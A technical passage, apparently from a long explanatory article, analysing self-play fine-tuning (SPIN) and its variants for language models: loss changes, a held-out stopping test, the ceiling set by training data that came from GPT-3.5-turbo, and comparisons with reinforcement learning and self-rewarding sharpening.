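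The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of pairs changes the model's parameters, can also collapse. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* tracked a SPIN run in which it fell from about 10⁴ to about 10⁻⁴. A collapse like this means that the model has separated nearly all its training pairs by a wide margin, which shrinks their weights, though it is easy to mistake for convergence. At the target, each pair would still have a weight of one half, and the gradients from different pairs would cancel only on average, so any one batch would still have a substantial gradient. If the shrinking weights alone caused the drop of eight orders of magnitude, the typical score gap was about 19. By that point the model has stopped learning from these pairs, whether or not its own answers have improved.

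### Three changes to the loss

SPACE scores each answer separately. With r(y) = log(p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)) and one generated answer per dataset answer, its loss is

L_SPACE = E[ℓ(r(y)) + ℓ(−r(y′))].

Lowering the probability of a dataset answer now always raises its term of the loss, so the model cannot reduce the loss by making both answers less likely. Wang and colleagues report that in their runs the scores of the dataset's answers rose in the first iteration and then stayed near zero, while the benchmark average rose at every iteration on both models. The loss has its exact minimum at p_data for any opponent, so a round that minimized it exactly would reach the target in one step, as SPIN does at λ = 1. Generating three answers per prompt instead of one helped in the first iteration, but the advantage was gone by the third.

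T-SPIN removes the opponent's probabilities from the score and adds a third answer, y₀, which the initial model writes:

L_T-SPIN = E[ℓ(α log p_θ(y|x) − α log p_θ(y′|x)) + β ℓ(α log p_θ(y′|x) − α log p_θ(y₀|x))].

The first term rewards the model for making the dataset's answer more probable than its own, which addresses the reversal described above. The second keeps some training signal when those two answers become hard to tell apart. T-SPIN improved at every iteration on both models, with its largest gains on GSM8K and IFEval.

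With this change, a model that has reached the target no longer stays there, so the property that SPIN's theorem establishes is lost. Suppose the model in the two-answer example started at a probability of 0.5 for answer A and has reached the target of 0.8. With the paper's default settings, α = 1 and β = 0.1, a round of T-SPIN trained to the exact minimum of its loss would move it back to 0.54. Short training keeps the model far from that minimum, so the benchmark gains are consistent with this calculation but depend on stopping early.

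SPIF replaces the logistic loss with squared errors. It pulls the score of each dataset answer towards 0.5 and that of each generated answer towards −0.5, so overshooting is penalized as much as falling short. A further penalty on the squared log-ratio keeps each round's model close to the previous round's. The gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100, and SPIF had the highest average on all three models. With the listed settings, a score of 0.5 requires a shift of 500 in log-probability, so the penalty probably restrains the model more than the squared errors do. Removing the penalty lowered the average on Qwen3-4B from 66.67 to 66.04. Over six rounds on that model, SPIF's scores stopped rising after the third.

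### A stopping test on held-out pairs

The theory suggests a more direct test than any of these, which is to check whether the average loss on fresh pairs can fall below its starting value of log 2 (about 0.693). By Lemma C.2, it can do so only if the opponent differs from the target. In the two-answer example, the lowest attainable loss starts at 0.597 and rises to 0.670 after one exact round at λ = 2, and to 0.688 after two.

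The test uses prompts and dataset answers set aside before training, ideally before SFT, because a model that has trained on those answers may imitate them unusually well. At the start of each round, the current opponent answers the held-out prompts. The model then trains on the other pairs as usual while you track the loss on the held-out ones. If that loss falls clearly below 0.693, the model can still tell the dataset answers from the opponent's, so another round has a difference to learn from. If it never does, the model no longer tells them apart and the run can stop.

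The loss on the training pairs can't replace the held-out loss, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising. Answers carried over from the previous round don't belong in the test either, because they come from a different opponent. A large λ can also make the held-out loss misleading. At λ = 5, a model that ranks most pairs correctly may still have a loss above log 2, because its few mistakes get large scores and add a lot to the loss. Recomputing the held-out loss with the scores multiplied by a smaller constant reveals this without retraining.

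If the loss is below log 2 by a small amount g, roughly 8/g pairs are needed for that gap to equal two standard errors. Detecting the gap of 0.005 that remains after the second round of the example would take about 1,500 pairs.

If the held-out loss is reliably below log 2, the distributions differ, and the shortfall is a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence from Lemma C.2. If the loss stays at log 2, the distributions may match, but a poor learning rate or too little data could also be the cause, so it is worth trying a few settings before stopping.

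This test and a benchmark can lead to very different conclusions, as they did in iteration 3 of Argilla's run. MT-Bench rose by only 0.05, which suggests convergence, but the loss on the evaluation pairs fell to 0.110, and the model gave the dataset's answer the higher score in 93% of them. Some of those pairs may contain answers from the previous round, which would make the task easier, but a loss this low would be hard to explain if the model had reached its target.

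A low loss also doesn't show what separates the two sources, which could as easily be length or a stock phrase as accuracy. Tunstall and colleagues found that models trained on the unfiltered UltraChat data tended to open answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The simplest way to find out whether another round would teach the model anything useful is to read the held-out pairs with the largest score gaps.

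## What the theorem implies for self-improvement without new human data

Another round of SPIN can teach a model only what the answers in its dataset contain. When Chen and colleagues ask whether a model can improve without "additional human annotated data", they mean data beyond the examples used for SFT. SPIN reuses those examples in every round and needs no new ones.

This dependence is visible in the loss, where only the dataset's answer y and the constant λ come from outside the model. If we replaced y with a second answer from the opponent, both answers would have the same distribution, and by the symmetry argument in the theorem's proof, the unchanged model would already minimise the loss. The model's own answers help training by showing where it currently differs from the examples, but they carry no information about which answers are good.

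### Who wrote the answers

The SPIN paper's abstract suggests that self-play could bring language models to human-level performance "without the need for expert opponents". The opponent is only the previous version of the model, but the method still needs expert examples to train on. No human wrote the examples used in the experiments.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built UltraChat by having two ChatGPT models talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*). ChatGPT also wrote most of the opening questions. For one part of the dataset, it listed 30 broad topics, divided each into 30 to 50 subtopics and wrote questions about each subtopic. Existing text entered mainly through the prompts, which included 10,000 passages from a web corpus for tasks such as summarising and rewriting. The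 assistant's replies, which SPIN treats as the target, all came from a model that Tunstall and colleagues identify as GPT-3.5-turbo.

The target distribution in these runs was therefore roughly that of GPT-3.5-turbo, after some filtering. Chen and colleagues report where the dialogues came from, yet they call the dataset human-annotated and conclude that SPIN needs no feedback from stronger models. They are right about feedback, but a stronger model wrote every example. The experiment is better described as distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Argilla's repeat was also distillation, with Mistral Large as the teacher.

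The student model scored lower than its teacher, GPT-3.5-turbo, on MT-Bench. SPIN's best score was 6.78, while Tunstall and colleagues list 7.94 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different groups and OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. Even so, the runs give no evidence that SPIN can reach human level, with or without human-written examples.

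### The ceiling

On any measure of answer quality, a model's average score is the average over possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities. A model whose probabilities equal the dataset's therefore has the same average quality as the dataset. Chen and colleagues accept this consequence of their theorem, writing that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling", and they propose a changing target as a way past it. Zeng and colleagues likewise describe SPIN as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations. SFT has the same ceiling because it has the same optimum.

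*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* argues that this kind of self-play cannot improve a model indefinitely, citing its six-round SPIF run, in which scores levelled off. The theory supports that conclusion better than the run does, because scores can level off for reasons other than reaching the target.

A model that starts out better than its examples gets worse as it approaches them. Suppose it answers correctly 90% of the time and the examples are correct 80% of the time. By the formula in Theorem 5.4, its accuracy falls to 86% after one exact round at λ = 2 and to 83% after a second. This is a realistic risk when training a recent model on UltraChat, whose answers date from 2023. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* notes that some dataset answers may be no better than the model's own, which makes their labels misleading.

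Its results for SPIN on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, are mixed. After three rounds, the MMLU score fell from 68.33 to 68.06, while ARC rose from 51.62 to 55.12. An easy precaution is to compare a sample of the dataset's answers with the model's own before starting. If the model's answers are usually better, SPIN will train it to imitate worse ones.

Training on good examples can also make a model worse. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) fine-tuned two coding models on solutions written by Claude, Codex and Grok. Both models scored 2.0 to 7.4 percentage points lower on a set of basic Python problems after training, whichever of the three had written the solutions. The method was SFT, so this is only indirect evidence about SPIN, but it shows how far a short run on limited data can leave a model below the level its target would allow.

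### How a model can outscore its examples

The ceiling applies to answers sampled from the model's distribution, and many tests don't sample answers this way. A model that always gives its likeliest answer can avoid the dataset's random errors, but not its consistent ones. Suppose that for each question, the dataset gives the correct answer with probability 0.8. A model that matches the dataset is right 80% of the time if it samples its answers, but 100% of the time if it always gives the likeliest one. If the dataset is instead always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the model is right 80% of the time with either method.

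This matters for the published results because ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and MMLU all take the option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. A model at SPIN's optimum could therefore score higher on them than we would expect from its training examples.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect in chess. The paper used the averaging argument above to prove that a model which exactly reproduces an equal mixture of experts can't beat the best of them. It also showed that the model can beat the best expert when sampled at a low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely outputs, provided that the most likely move is on average better than the best expert's play.

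To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on Lichess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The training data contained only moves and results. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The researchers suggest that stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual blunders to average out, and they found less variety in that group's moves. They describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of a model finding solutions beyond human experts.

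*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows how large the effect can be when errors are independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues made up a set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of them and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged.

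UltraChat leaves less room for this because its answers came from one family of models. A systematic error in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers probably recurs throughout the dataset, so the most likely answer repeats it.

Abreu and colleagues also describe a way past the ceiling that doesn't depend on averaging. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, a model trained on both may be able to name the founder and then the birthplace, though neither expert could do both. SPIN's theorem fixes the model's answers only for prompts from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover such a question if it is unlike those in the dataset. The answer then depends on how the model generalises.

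A model may also do better than its target before matching it. With λ below 1, an exact SPIN round overshoots the target, so if the training examples are usually right, the model can temporarily be right more often than they are.

*Beyond the Teacher* (2026) documents a different kind of overshoot in on-policy distillation, which trains a student towards its teacher's probabilities on text that the student produced. In one task from a text-based simulation of household chores, the student had to heat an apple, and it picked up the teacher's good behaviour faster than its bad behaviour. After 15 updates, the probability that the student would go to the microwave had risen from about 0.0001 to 0.87. The probability that it would then correctly heat the apple had fallen from 0.82 to 0.58, but the teacher's probability for that action was only 0.076.

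At their peak, both students in the study solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, compared with 16.0% and 4.7% for the teachers. If SPIN behaves similarly, the best model in a run may appear before the one that most closely matches the dataset. That is a reason to keep and test the model from every round.

### Where the gains in mathematics came from

None of the three parts of UltraChat is devoted to mathematics, yet much of SPIN's original gain came from GSM8K. The model may have already learned the mathematics during pretraining, and SPIN may have made this ability easier to use. The original run fits this explanation well, since SPIN mostly restored a GSM8K score that SFT had lowered.

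In later experiments, SPIN did more than undo harm from SFT. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, SFT raised the GSM8K scores of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B by 3.6 and 0.8 points, and SPIN raised them more. The models might still have been drawing on abilities they already had, for example by learning to write out their working, but these scores aren't enough to tell.

A better test of whether SPIN teaches a model anything new would be to sample many answers to each problem from the starting model. If the correct answer is usually among them, SPIN probably made a solution the model could already produce more likely. If the correct answer almost never appears, the model has learned something new.

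### Training signals other than a fixed set of answers

SPIN's theorem does not limit self-improvement by other methods. Its proof requires one answer in every pair to come from a fixed distribution, p_data, so the theorem does not apply to methods that choose the better answer in some other way, even if the model generates all of its own training data.

| Method | What decides which answer is better | What comes from outside the model |
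|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The dataset's answer always wins | The dataset's answers |
| AlphaGo Zero | The result of the game | The rules of Go |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | A program tests each answer | The problems and the tests |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | A reward model trained on people's choices | Those choices |
| Self-rewarding models | The model rates its own answers | The prompts and the instructions for rating |
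| Self-play on self-written tasks | A checking program or the model itself | The checking program, if there is one |

Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Both train against earlier versions of themselves. AlphaGo Zero can learn good moves that no human has ever played, because the rules of Go determine who wins. But SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the winner, even when the model's answer is better.

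Training a language model is more like training a Go program when its answers can be checked. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The solution doesn't have to resemble an existing one. *Compete Then Collaborate* compared this kind of reinforcement learning with imitation on the same problems. On held-out competition problems, the student's score fell from 5.9% to 2.9% after SFT on all three teachers' solutions. Reinforcement learning raised it to 7.4%, and a longer run peaked at 8.8% before returning to 7.4%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The percentages match 4, 2, 5 and 6 correct answers out of 68, so the whole improvement may be only one or two problems.

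When no program can check an answer, a reward model can score it instead. According to Zeng and colleagues, reward models guide language models towards better answers than those in the SFT data. How far the language model can improve then depends on how well the reward model distinguishes good answers from bad ones, including answers unlike any it was trained on.

### When a model judges its own answers

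In the version of self-rewarding training that Chen and colleagues mention, a model rates its own answers and then trains on the ratings with repeated DPO. Training a model on its own output can't create information that it lacks, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model is often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Training can therefore improve the model by making the answers that it rates highly more likely, which they call sharpening.

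One form of sharpening works like SPIN's opponent update, with the model's rating of its own answers as the score. It multiplies each answer's probability by exp(rating/λ) and rescales the results so they sum to one.

Huang and colleagues focus on the simplest rating, the answer's log-probability under the starting model. At λ = 1, the new probabilities are proportional to the squares of the old ones. With two possible answers, a model's probability of being right rises from 0.8 to 0.94, whereas SPIN would leave it at 0.8 if that were the target probability. But sharpening helps only when the model is more confident in correct answers, so a probability of 0.4 drops to 0.31.

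Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from a model and kept the one with the highest probability under that model. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step and can miss the most likely complete answer. Fine-tuning on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. The main theoretical limit is coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. If the model almost never produces a good answer, selecting among its samples can't help. However, Huang and colleagues prove that a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes overcome this limit.

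*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much seven Qwen-1.5 models would gain on GSM8K by filtering their own answers. When each model rated its answers with a multiple-choice check and kept roughly the top fifth for each question, accuracy rose by 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Having the models reason before giving a yes-or-no verdict was more dependable. It added 1.6 to 4.1 points for every model except the smallest, at 0.5 billion parameters, which gained nothing. Because the benefit depends this much on the model and the form of the check, it makes sense to measure it on a few hundred problems with known answers before training a model on its own verdicts.
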